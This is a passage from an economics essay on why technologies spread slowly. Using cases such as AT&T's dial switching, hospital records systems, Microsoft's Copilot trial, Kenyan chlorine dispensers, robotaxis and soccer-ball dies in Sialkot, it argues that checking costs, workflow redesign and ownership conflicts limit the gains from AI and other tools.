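Connecting a call, though, was tied to almost everything else the company did. The operator who answered also timed the call and wrote the ticket that clerks used to prepare the bill. Operators also helped callers who had the wrong number and handled emergencies. Telephones had no dials. Subscribers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, which suited a human listener but not a machine. Somebody at AT&T had to think of printing letters beside the digits on the dial so that callers could spell the start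 of the exchange's name. The company also had to print new directories, rewire or rebuild exchanges, hire mechanics, teach the public to dial, and get regulators to approve any price changes, since it was replacing wages with capital.

Feigenbaum and Gross turn this into a simple model. The firm carries out several activities, such as billing and customer service. Each one needs its own task and also the shared task of switching calls. For each activity,

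cost = 1 − ½α(s + t) − β × (1 if s = t, otherwise 0)

Here *s* is 1 if machines do the switching and 0 if operators do it, and *t* is the same for the activity's own task. The saving from automating both tasks is α, and β is the additional saving when both tasks are done the same way, either by hand or by machine. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. With both tasks done by hand, the activity costs 0.8. If the firm automates only the switching, the cost rises to 0.85, because the firm saves 0.15 but loses 0.2. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.5. Automating only the switching therefore leaves the firm worse off, even though the machine is better at it than the operator. This happens whenever β is greater than half of α. Automating everything may still pay, but the firm must then cover the fixed cost of converting every task at once, which is easier in a large market.

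The model assumes that matching methods are valuable and doesn't measure how valuable. The paper's statistical evidence addresses a narrower question, whether the workforce changed around the machine. Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of cities switching to dial service, and found 688 that had switched by April 1940. They then used census records to compare smaller cities before and after the switch with cities that hadn't switched. AT&T had plainly done more than replace operators with machines. The number of operators fell by nearly half, but the number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers in the industry grew, and the remaining operators were older on average.

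Redesign explains only part of the 90 years. The early machines were also not capable enough. AT&T found in trials in the early 1900s that they brought no material saving and no better service than operators did, and they took about another decade to match operators on speed and errors. Most small exchanges had little to gain from the machines because their operators were not overwhelmed. Dial service had reached 32% of the AT&T system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the rest followed as the equipment improved and towns grew. Co-invention probably explains a good deal of the delay around the first conversions and much less of the four decades after 1940.

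### Electronic records in American hospitals

The AT&T study covers only one firm, but thousands of hospitals bought broadly the same kind of technology, some in places where it was easier to get help with it than in others. Some analysts had hoped that electronic medical records would eventually cut American health spending by a third or more, according to *Does Health Information Technology Reduce Costs?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. A hospital that buys the software has to connect it to its laboratories and billing office, and its doctors and nurses have to change how they order tests and write notes. That takes people who understand both computers and hospitals.

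Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues (2014), in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, followed operating costs at thousands of US hospitals between 1996 and 2009. On average, hospitals that adopted electronic records had slightly higher costs. Costs rose everywhere at first, but they fell after three years in areas with a lot of information technology, while elsewhere they were still higher after six years.

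The comparison is between sites with similar technology and different complements, so it points to a friction. But hospitals did not adopt at random, and those in places like Boston or San Francisco may differ from others in many ways, including how well they are managed. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, discuss data on 86,879 American workplaces in 2000 that help a little with this objection. Workplaces in larger cities were more likely than others to have adopted advanced internet applications that take expertise to set up, such as software that ties a firm's departments together. They were somewhat less likely to have adopted email and web browsing, which take very little expertise. If city firms were just better run, they should have led in both. This isn't conclusive either, because remote firms have more to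 gain from email, as Agrawal and colleagues stress.

Their review, which shares an author with the hospital study, adds that large hospitals gained more than small ones and that many adopters failed. Workflow friction therefore does more than delay gains, since some hospitals bought the software, went through the disruption and had gained little six years later. Measured productivity also tends to dip for some years after firms invest in information technology, but hospitals outside the favoured areas showed no sign of recovery during the study. The NBER summary predicted that results would improve as the necessary skills became more widely available.

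### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and Thailand has few specialists to check for it. Nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had built a deep learning system that detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy, about as good as a specialist, and could give a result while the patient waited.

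Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied clinics' early use of the system in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). They observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in two provinces between November 2018 and August 2019. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of the 1,838 images nurses submitted, or 21%, as too poor to grade.

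The main reason was lighting. A good photograph of the retina needs a wide pupil, and so a dark room, but only two of the clinics had a room they could set aside and darken. Under the old routine, a slightly blurred picture was often good enough, since the specialist could still interpret it and the nurse could see for herself whether an eye looked healthy. Now a rejected picture meant that the patient had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a missed day of work. Some nurses were so unhappy about this that they discouraged patients from taking part.

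Slow internet connections also delayed screening. The system ran on remote computers, and uploading an image could take 60 to 90 seconds while patients queued. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the nurses screened 100 people that day instead of the usual 200.

This was partly a friction and partly a system that wasn't good enough. Google had set a strict standard for images to avoid wrong diagnoses, and a model that could read darker pictures safely would have rejected fewer. A model that ran on a computer in the clinic would not have needed the connection. But the automatic referral was a rule that people had written, and they could change it without a better model. The researchers later arranged for a specialist to review rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't establish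 how much the system improved patients' health or would have improved it in better rooms. It is more useful as evidence that a test on good photographs left out most of what the nurses had to deal with.

### Microsoft's Copilot trial

None of these studies could be randomised, but Microsoft ran a randomised trial of a tool that needs no new wiring or rooms. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside the email, meeting and word-processing programs they already used, and the other half did not. For six months the researchers tracked how long people spent in each program, but not what they wrote.

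Copilot reduced the time workers spent on email right away. They had been spending 11.7 hours a week on it, and those with Copilot spent 1.3 hours less. For people who used the tool in more than half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many conversations as before, and just as promptly. Regular users also gained about four hours a week in uninterrupted blocks of at least half an hour.

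Time spent in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot most in meetings, for instance to summarize what they had missed. The number of documents that workers completed as main author did not change either. Dillon and colleagues argue that changing these things requires coordination. People can handle their email however they like, but they can't shorten a weekly meeting alone or take over writing more reports unless colleagues agree. Some workers did start arriving late to meetings or leaving early slightly more often, which they could do without anyone's agreement.

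Another possible explanation is that meetings became more useful, so workers held on to them. When a tool makes an activity more productive, people may do more of it, and the extra could cancel out the time saved. If so, one would expect the kinds of meeting to have changed, but the researchers found little sign of this apart from a small increase in the number of recurring meetings.

Two results fit the coordination argument less well. Regular users finished documents with several authors about 25% faster but showed no improvement on those they edited alone, although the argument suggests the opposite. Shared documents took 12 days on average, so there was more waiting time to cut. The researchers also expected bigger changes in teams where more people had Copilot, but found no significant difference. However, firms could buy only 300 licences each, and even in the better-supplied half of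 the sample, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had one. If redesigning a meeting takes the whole team, this trial was unlikely to detect it.

Copilot use varied widely between firms. On average, people with a licence used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. Which firm a person worked for explained 26% of the variation in use, while the person's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12%. All of these firms had volunteered for early access, so something else about them made the difference. The researchers suggest training or management, neither of which they could observe.

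The tools of 2023 were much weaker than today's, and better ones might have changed meetings more. Yet firms were still reporting the same pattern this autumn. In *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026), a workplace consultant says individuals report gains that their companies can't find in their results, and executives at a private dinner thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. This evidence is thin, since some of the people quoted sell advice on reorganisation, but it agrees with the trial, where the average licence holder gained an hour or so a week and the organisation around them didn't change.

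### Who pays for the new design

Reorganising tends to cost money before it brings in any. Factory owners had to build new plants, AT&T had to convert whole exchanges, and hospitals' costs rose for the first few years even where they later fell. Copilot immediately saved workers time on email because that didn't require redesigning their work. But the firms in that trial, like the Thai clinics, still had most of the reorganising to do. A forecast that spreads these one-off costs evenly over the years would get the timing wrong.

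A workable design is easier to find once somebody else has found one. After its first conversions, AT&T followed a standard procedure: it installed the equipment, sent out dial telephones and directories, trained the public, hired temporary operators and then switched the wires over. Later exchanges avoided many of the early mistakes. Suppliers also had an interest in spreading what they knew. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering for free, because it wanted to sell them electricity. Henry Ford let other firms see how his assembly lines worked, and the method spread quickly in the 1920s. The hospital results suggest that some of this knowledge spreads through the people who have it, so a hospital may have to wait until enough of them live nearby.

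The cost of carrying out the design falls much less, since every clinic needs its own dark room. Established firms must also scrap the arrangement they already have. Devine notes that electric utilities found it easier to sell to manufacturers who were building a new factory than to those with their own generators. New firms can therefore be important in spreading a technology that requires redesign, even if it is no cheaper for them to buy.

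Copying a design is easier than inventing one, so each firm also has a reason to let another go first. That can slow adoption even when everyone expects the technology to be profitable. AT&T had less reason to wait than an insurer with one claims department, because it could use its discoveries in hundreds of cities. For AI, the software companies that sell the tools may do much of this design work, because they can sell a good design many times over. Bresnahan and Greenstein's results suggest a limit to that, since standard tools helped least where a firm's applications were unusual.

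Some technologies spread without any redesign of the work around them. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that vaccines and antibiotics spread fast in the mid-twentieth century without significantly changing how doctors worked. They also cite Agrawal and colleagues, who distinguish uses of AI that fit into an existing system from uses that require a new one. A bank can replace its fraud detector with a better one because the new one takes in the same transactions and gives the same kind of warning. A shop that uses AI to send customers goods before they order them needs new warehouses, new arrangements for returns and probably a different business model. Yet each use might appear as a single task on a list of what AI can do.

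## Convenience and hygiene: small costs paid at every use

A tool that fits into an existing system can still be more trouble than it is worth. Convenience and hygiene frictions recur each time the tool is used, so people keep comparing it with the old way of doing the job.

### The full cost of a use

Somebody who is free to choose has a reason to use a tool only if

price + fetching and setting up + explaining + waiting + checking + upkeep < cost of the old way

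with every item in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars. Tests of AI models usually measure the quality of the output and sometimes the price and the wait. They rarely measure the rest.

Suppose a task takes a worker ten minutes by hand. An AI system does it in one minute, but the worker first spends four minutes gathering the background it needs and then four minutes checking the result. The whole job takes nine minutes, so the worker saves only one minute even though the AI is ten times as fast. One extra minute spent looking for a file would eliminate that saving. An AI that answered instantly would raise the saving from one minute to two, while halving the checking time would raise it to three. The worker can sometimes reuse the background. If it serves ten tasks, gathering it takes an average of 24 seconds per task, and the saving rises to 4.6 minutes per task.

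Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, did a similar sum for real work. They and others at OpenAI collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without labels to show which was which. The experts had needed 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But the professionals took 109 minutes to assess a piece of work, and they preferred GPT-5's version only 39% of the time. If an expert tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the rejected tasks from scratch, the average time is

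4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. GPT-4o, an older model, worked 327 times as fast as the experts, but they preferred its version only 12.5% of the time. An expert who tried it first would have taken about 15% longer than one who ignored it.

This formula is unfavorable to the AI. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an expert redid only that share of the rejected tasks, the speedup would be about 2.2. Current models would also win far more often than GPT-5 did. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that review time limits the speedup however good the model is. Even with perfect drafts, each task would still take 4.5 minutes for the model and 109 minutes for the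 expert's review, so the speedup could not exceed 3.6. An instant model would raise that limit only to 3.7, whereas halving the review time would raise it to 6.8.

The 109 minutes are a rough guide. They come from graders who were seeing the task for the first time, and people probably review work they commissioned themselves faster. The formula also leaves out the review that human work usually gets. On the other hand, it doesn't count the time somebody spent writing full instructions for the AI. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data.

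### How much checking is worth doing

Better models should need less checking, and Lijo has a model of how much less. Suppose a draft contains one defect with probability *q*. A worker who checks for *V* minutes finds a defect that is there with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Repairing a defect costs *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes later on, often for somebody else. The worker should go on checking until one more minute would save less than a minute of expected trouble. The best checking time is then

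V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

and below an error rate of q† checking isn't worth doing at all.

If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so that a missed defect loses ten hours, the threshold q† is about 0.85%. The worker should check for about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10%, and for less than one minute at 1%. While the error rate stays above the threshold, each tenfold fall saves 11.5 minutes of checking, but the share of drafts that go out with a defect stays at 0.85% because the worker uses the whole benefit of the better model to save time.

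All this assumes that the worker knows the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, somebody has to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects. This checking would be needed even if the model were perfect, so it is a friction, but the burden per document falls with scale. For an insurer with a million claims, 352 careful checks are a tiny share of the work, but a firm that writes 50 such documents a year would need about seven years to complete them, and arguably would have to start again with each new version of the model.

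The formula depends on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo shows that the logarithmic rule does not hold for other curves. No one has shown that people check this way. Lijo's experiment used an AI reviewer (Claude Sonnet 5.5) to check AI drafts of short financial briefs. In 96% of the reviews, the reviewer looked up either none of the figures or all nine, switching from one to the other at a stated error rate between 2% and 5%. Under the costs written into its instructions, checking broke even at an error rate of 4.5%. So a small change in the cost of checking, or in the expected error rate, can switch checking fully on or off. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts had an error, though the true figure was 30%, a wrong number got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when the reviewer was given the true rate.

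People who find it too much work to check a tool's output can keep using the tool without checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this will become common, because the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying the result, and firms under competitive pressure will deploy unverified work rather than wait for people to review it. Something like this may have happened in a trial that Lijo reanalysed, in which consultants used GPT-4 on a problem that researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26 minutes and 60% got the right answer, while those without AI took 38 minutes and 84.5% got it right. By Lijo's calculation, the time saved was worth having only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. The effort of checking may therefore slow adoption less than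 one would expect and lower the quality of work more, and a forecast based on hours saved would miss that drop in quality.

### Chlorine and hand rub

A few public health programmes have come close to changing convenience while leaving the technology alone.

Adding dilute chlorine to drinking water reduced reported diarrhoea in children by 29% in randomised trials. *Social Engineering* (Kremer, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) studied a part of rural western Kenya where local shops sold a bottle of chlorine for about 30 US cents, enough for a household for a month or more. Over 70% of people had heard of the brand, and 68% named dirty water as a cause of diarrhoea without prompting. Yet fewer than 10% of households treated their water. To do so, they had to buy the bottle, then add a capful to each 20-litre can, shake it and wait half an hour.

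The researchers put a tank of chlorine next to the spring where people filled their cans. One turn of a knob released the right dose for a can, and the walk home did the mixing and used up most of the wait. The chlorine was free. Each community also chose a neighbour to promote it, whom the researchers paid for the first six months. Other communities got a promoter on the same pay but no dispenser, and each household in the survey there got a coupon for one free bottle. The researchers then visited homes and tested the water for chlorine:

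| Time since the start | No programme | Promoter and one free bottle | Promoter and dispenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 4.1% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| 3–6 months | 8.5% | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| 16–24 months | 7.5% | 20.2% | 56.5% |
| 28–36 months | 13.8% | 26.3% | 56.2% |

The dispenser kept more than half of households treating their water for over two years after the payments to promoters ended. At three weeks, though, it had done no better than the free bottle. Most households with a coupon for a free bottle still had chlorine at home then, so the two groups paid the same price and differed mainly in convenience. The dispenser did better as the bottles ran out. The researchers gave a separate group seven free bottles at home, and 58% of those households had chlorine in their water two to seven months later, about as many as with the dispenser. Coupons for half-price bottles had very little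 effect, and households used only about 9% of them.

So the price explains much of the result, probably along with not having to go back to the shop. The dispenser was also public, so neighbours could see who used it, and it reminded people at the right moment. Promotion mattered too. The dispenser raised use by 33 percentage points after three to six months with an unpaid volunteer promoting it, and by 53 with a paid promoter. Kremer and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their design can't separate convenience from the other influences. But the chemical was the same in every group, so it wasn't the obstacle. Ignorance wasn't the main problem either, because talks and scripted messages from outsiders had little lasting effect.

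The dispenser shifts the chore to whoever refills its tank, which holds about a month's supply for a couple of hundred people. The researchers estimated the cost at 25 to 50 cents per person per year if many communities took part, far less than for bottled chlorine, whose packaging and delivery cost much more than the chemical. Even so, raising the money remained difficult, according to *Community chlorine dispensers for better health* (2018) from J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises trials of anti-poverty programmes.

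Hospitals had a similar problem with handwashing. Staff know that it prevents infection, but washing at a sink takes time and they may need to do it dozens of times a day. From the mid-1990s a teaching hospital in Geneva promoted an alcohol rub that staff could use at the bedside. *Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene* (Didier Pittet and others, 2000) describes seven surveys in which observers recorded more than 20,000 occasions that called for hand cleaning. Staff cleaned their hands on 48% of these occasions in 1994 and 66% in 1997. Use of the rub rose from 3.5 litres per 1,000 patient-days in 1993 to 15.4 in 1998. In a later review, Pittet wrote that using the rub takes less time than washing with soap, works faster and irritates the skin less.

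The study had no comparison group, and the hospital ran a campaign alongside the hand rub. But washing with soap and water stayed at about the same level, and almost all the extra hand cleaning came from the quicker method, so the campaign did not simply make everyone more careful. The prevalence of infections caught in the hospital also fell, from 16.9% to 9.9%, though other changes over those years may have contributed. Hand cleaning clearly improved among nurses and nursing assistants, but doctors still cleaned their hands poorly, so making the job quicker was not enough for everyone.

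### Robotaxis without drivers

A taxi driver does small jobs that aren't usually counted as driving, such as shutting a door that a passenger left open, noticing when someone is about to be sick, wiping the seat and filling the tank. A company that replaces the driver has to find another way to do each of them.

Robotaxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, can't leave until every door is shut, Euronews (2026) reported. In Atlanta, Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash began a trial that alerted nearby couriers when a door needed closing. Fortune (2026) described an offer that started at $6.25, and 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars* reported one of around $10. In Los Angeles, workers for the roadside assistance company Honk could get up to $24 to close a door, and they also towed cars whose batteries had run out, according to Autoblog's *Waymo’s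 Robotaxis Can’t Close Their Own Doors*.

The companies called an open door a "rare event". If it happened on one trip in 200 and cost $24 each time, it would add 12 cents a trip, which is trivial next to a driver's wages. That cost should also nearly disappear, because Waymo expects to fit its future vehicles with automated doors and can spread the design cost over every car it builds.

Cleaning is harder to design away. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, writes that passengers behave worse without a driver to deter them, and that staff then have to clean up. The story follows Reist's (2026) interview with an anonymous contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots, published as *Cleaning Up Poop* in the *Bay Area Current*. The *Current* is openly hostile to Waymo, and one worker's worst stories don't show how often these things happen. Still, passengers are probably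 less tidy than they would be with a driver watching. The number of messes will grow roughly in line with the number of trips, so the cleaning cost per trip won't fall much as the fleet grows, although cleaners at a busy depot will spend less time idle.

Charging costs about the same per mile at any fleet size, but it can go wrong for many cars at once. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, describes how fireworks and traffic jams in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 ran down the batteries of many robotaxis, which then made the jams worse. The city's mayor asked members of Congress for tougher rules. A fleet operator therefore needs enough chargers and recovery crews for its worst day. Guillaud also recalls that Cruise, another robotaxi operator, had 1.5 remote workers per car, who stepped in every two to five kilometres. That was mostly a shortfall in capability, since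 a better driving system would need less help, but even with a perfect system the cars would still need cleaning.

Waymo has expanded despite these frictions, and by August 2026 it operated in ten American cities as well as the San Francisco Bay Area. This is probably because a robotaxi saves a lot of labor on each trip. If a car makes 20 trips a day and needs half an hour of cleaning and charging work, that comes to a minute and a half per trip, compared with perhaps 15 minutes or more of a driver's time.

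### Records, permissions and unmaintained software

Software needs upkeep too, just as doctors have to wipe an ultrasound probe between patients. The work is small each time, nobody gets credit for it, and skipping it causes trouble later.

An AI system that handles customers' letters has to identify which of three addresses on file is current. Correcting the backlog of bad records is a one-off job and counts as workflow friction. Keeping the records clean is hygiene friction, because customers keep moving and staff keep spelling customers' names differently. The cost of this upkeep depends on how many records a firm has and how many systems hold them, and hardly at all on how often the records are used, so the cost per use falls as a firm uses AI for more things. An insurer that uses the same clean records for claims, marketing and fraud detection can spread the cost across all three, while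 a firm with only one use for them may not find the upkeep worthwhile.

The work of managing permissions can grow faster than the number of AI agents. Somebody has to decide which files each agent may open, give it a login and withdraw that login when the project ends. Five agents and ten systems make 50 possible pairings, and doubling both makes 200. Firms can give every agent in a department the same access, but then some agents can see more than they need, which increases the damage if one of them goes wrong. The GDPval tasks don't capture this problem because Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that needed personal data or a company's own software, so their expert never waits for the IT department to approve an account.

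A large bank can spread the cost of a security team over all its systems, but its risk grows with each agent that can read strangers' emails or spend customers' money. Security is one case where upkeep can stop a project altogether. In November, Peck reported that companies were putting off major changes because of security concerns, with banks worried about hacks and about agents buying things customers didn't want. The evidence comes from consultants, who hear more from worried clients than from contented ones.

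Cheap AI coding adds another kind of upkeep, because it makes it worth writing small programs that nobody would have paid a developer for. Suppose an analyst gets an AI to write one in half an hour, and it saves ten minutes a week, or nearly nine hours a year. If a supplier changes its file format four times a year and each change takes an hour to fix, the analyst is still about four hours ahead after the first year. But when the analyst leaves, the next person may not know what the program does or notice when it goes wrong. The upkeep per program does not fall as a firm adds more of them, and it may rise if they depend on each other. Software companies sell the same program to many customers, who share the cost of maintaining it, but that saving disappears if AI lets every employee have a personal version. AI may also do more of the repairs, at least where somebody notices that one is due.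 This argument is based on reasoning, with little measurement to support it.

### Whether such small costs matter

Readers may reasonably doubt that four minutes of checking could affect an economy. People put up with more inconvenience for a tool they value, and the delay looks trivial next to the gains that AI companies promise.

Small inconveniences matter partly because they recur. A worker who does a four-minute check 20 times a day spends 293 hours a year on it, or about seven working weeks. That time takes up the attention of skilled people, which may be the scarcest input inside AI companies.

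A small inconvenience can decide whether people use a tool when the tool saves little time. Suppose a tool would save 0 to 10 minutes per task before any inconvenience, spread evenly, for an average of 5. If each use adds 2 minutes of inconvenience, people stop using the tool for the 20% of tasks where it saves less than that, and they save an average of 4 minutes on the rest. The total saving falls by 36%. Only 4 points of that come from the tasks where people stopped using the tool, because it saved little time on them, and the other 32 come from the added inconvenience on the remaining tasks. If the tool would save only 0 to 4 minutes per task, the same 2 minutes cut use by half and the total saving by 75%.

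A Kenyan trial supports the idea that small nuisances mostly put off people who had little to gain. According to J-PAL's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*, giving households vouchers for free chlorine, instead of having health workers hand it out, screened out 88% of those that would have accepted the chlorine but not used it, and few of those that would have used it. Counting the households that took chlorine would have made the voucher look like a serious obstacle, although it did little to reduce the number drinking treated water.

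The objection is right in some cases. Cleaning barely affects the case for a robotaxi, because the saving on each trip is so large. Convenience also makes little difference when something else is already stopping people. In the Stanford trial, personal scanners had little effect, perhaps because the interns had no time to scan anyway.

Convenience probably matters a good deal in office work, where savings often come in small pieces. In Microsoft's Copilot trial, workers with the tool spent 1.3 hours less a week on email. For somebody who deals with 200 emails a week, that saves 23 seconds per email. If the assistant had taken half a minute longer to open or check each time, they would have lost time overall. Conversely, where many tasks are almost worth using AI for, a modest gain in convenience could increase use quickly without any improvement in the model.

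To predict how quickly use falls as inconvenience grows, a forecaster would need to know how AI's savings vary from task to task, and trials rarely show that. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the 19% average slowdown is compatible with AI helping on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

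## Ownership: who controls, gains and answers for the result

A worker who spends four minutes checking an AI's draft does the extra work, but the employer usually keeps the saving, which is a small example of ownership friction.

Owning a technology can mean three different things. Whoever owns the *asset* controls the machine or software and decides when it runs. Whoever owns the *gain* keeps the money or time it saves. Whoever owns the *blame* has to answer for its mistakes. In a one-person business all of these fall to the same person, but in most organisations they don't. Anyone in a position to block the technology has a reason to accept it only if

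own share of the gain > own costs + own share of the expected harm

Suppose an insurer's claims department pays $60,000 a year for software that saves the company $100,000, but another department keeps $80,000 of the saving. The claims department loses $40,000 a year, so its manager will probably find reasons to wait.

### Soccer balls in Sialkot

Firms in the Pakistani city of Sialkot make about 30 million soccer balls a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. To make the panels, a cutter places a metal die by hand on a sheet of artificial leather, and a hydraulic press stamps them out. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so cutters waste only about 8% of the sheet, compared with 20% to 24% for pentagons, which leave gaps.

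Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, describe a die they invented that wastes less material. A consultant they paid $4,125 had failed to find an improvement. Then one of the researchers noticed a better cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. Mathematicians already knew the pattern as the densest known way to pack pentagons. The new die let a cutter get 272 pentagons from a sheet instead of about 250. That lowered the total cost of a ball by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The median firm would recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

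In May 2012 the researchers gave the die and a 30-minute demonstration to 35 randomly chosen firms. Another 18 firms got $300 in cash, the price of the die, and 79 got nothing. They expected the firms with the die to adopt it quickly. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. None of the firms given cash had done so, and one of the 79 given nothing had.

When the researchers asked 18 of the non-adopters why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. More than 90% of firms in the city paid cutters a fixed rate per panel or ball, with nothing for saving leather. The new die needed more careful placement, so cutters worked more slowly, at least at first. In a later test they took about 27% longer per sheet. Pentagons take up roughly a third of cutting time, so a cutter on an unchanged rate would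 have earned about 8% less per hour, or some $12 a month on a typical income of $150. The median firm stood to save about $149 a month per cutter, easily enough to make up the difference, but few owners offered to. The one adopter among the 79 firms, which went on to buy 40 dies, paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus.

In September 2013 the researchers randomly divided the 31 surviving firms from the first group into two. They reminded all the owners about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 of the firms they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner, and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120 for showing the owner that they had mastered the new method. Ten firms accepted. Five of the 13 non-adopters among these 15 firms adopted the die within six months. None of the 13 non-adopters in the other group did, although one adopted it in the next six months.

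The cutters had been giving owners bad information. At one firm, a cutter told the researchers privately that he got 10 to 12 extra pentagons a sheet with the die, then told the owner that he got "only 2 to 4". The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot and watched him get 275 pentagons, and the firm adopted the die.

The experiment was small, but no other random split of these firms could have given a more extreme result after six months. It can't separate the effect of the money from that of the explanation, free practice sheets and $50 for overheads that the same firms received. Atkin and colleagues argue that the payments did not work simply by covering the firms' switching costs. For such small costs to explain the delay, nine in ten firms would have had to face interest rates of about 14% a month or more, but owners reported paying between 9% and 25% a year.

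An earlier die gives better evidence about the cutters' motives. In 1994 firms in Sialkot began replacing a die that cut one pentagon at a time with one that cut two. The new die saved no leather but was much faster, so cutters on piece rates earned more per hour. All 14 owners who could remember the timing said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters. These were much the same workshops with the same pay scheme, so a general reluctance to change can't explain why the later die failed.

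Owners surely knew that cutters had their own interests, yet they took their advice. Atkin and colleagues explain this with a model in which a new tool can be one of three types. Neither side wants a tool that is slower and saves nothing, both want one that is faster at the same cost, and only the owner wants one that saves material but slows the cutter down. An owner who can't tell which type has arrived does well to listen to the cutter, because the advice is wrong only about the third type. The owner could promise a higher rate for any tool that saves material, but setting up such a contract isn't worth the trouble if such tools are rare. Owners gave a similar reason when the researchers asked why they had not paid cutters to use the die. Their most common answer was that workers would then expect extra payments in future.

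### Laundries and washing machines

In the early twentieth century, American families could send their washing to commercial laundries, which collected it and returned it damp, dry or fully ironed, depending on what the customer paid. Electric washing machines for the home were spreading at about the same time, but users still had to fill the machine, feed the wet clothes through a wringer, hang them up and iron them. The laundries saved households much more labour, yet they lost most of their family trade to the machines.

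The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan tells this story in her 1983 book *More Work for Mother*, as one of several cases where Americans rejected shared or commercial ways of doing housework. She argues that families valued privacy and control over their own affairs more than technical efficiency. With its own machine, a family could wash when it liked, nobody else handled its clothes, and a favourite shirt didn't disappear for days or come back damaged.

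Money also mattered, and its effect depended on who gained the time saved. Suppose a weekly wash takes four hours with a machine at home, or half an hour of bundling and putting away if a laundry does it. The machine costs $100 and lasts ten years, which comes to about 30 cents a week with soap and power, while the laundry charges $1.50. The laundry then saves 3.5 hours for an extra $1.20, or about 34 cents an hour. A household would pay that if it valued the housewife's time at more than 34 cents an hour, but she earned no wage, so the value of her hours didn't appear in the household's budget.

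Washing machines did not give housewives much more free time. Joann Vanek compared time-use surveys in 1974 and found that American women without paid jobs did a little over 50 hours of housework a week in both the 1920s and the 1960s, and that laundry took slightly longer in the later period. Families owned more clothes and washed them more often, and women did washing at home that had once gone to laundries and washerwomen. A forecaster in 1920 could have correctly predicted that machines would take over the washing and still have been wrong to expect women to spend less time on it.

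This case fits the definition of a friction less well than the soccer ball case does. A household that prefers privacy to spare time isn't making a mistake, and no missing complement is holding it back. Here, who owned the asset affected which version of the technology won, and so how much labour it saved, more than how quickly the technology spread.

Robotaxis resemble the laundry and private cars the washing machine. The comparison holds in part, because people who already own a car face a similar calculation. Suppose a car costs $6,000 a year to own and 20 cents a mile to run, and the household drives 10,000 miles a year. The full cost is 80 cents a mile, so a robotaxi at 70 cents would save the household $1,000 a year and all the driving. But once the household owns the car, the next trip costs 20 cents a mile in the car and 70 cents in the robotaxi. The household saves money only if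 it gives up the car, which means relying on the service for airport runs, holidays and trips with child seats. A family with two cars can try the service with less risk by giving up only one.

Robotaxis also differ from laundries in important ways. A robotaxi takes minutes to arrive, whereas a laundry kept clothes for days. Private cars today do none of the driving, while a washing machine did some of the washing, so the closer equivalent would be a self-driving car that a family could buy. Sharing a fleet also saves less than one might think, because commuters want their cars at the same hour, while a laundry could spread its work over the week. And robotaxi companies can grow for years by replacing taxis before they have to persuade anybody to sell a car. The laundries are therefore a reason to expect slower growth in robotaxi use for car owners' everyday trips, but they are little guide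 to robotaxis as a whole.

### AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease

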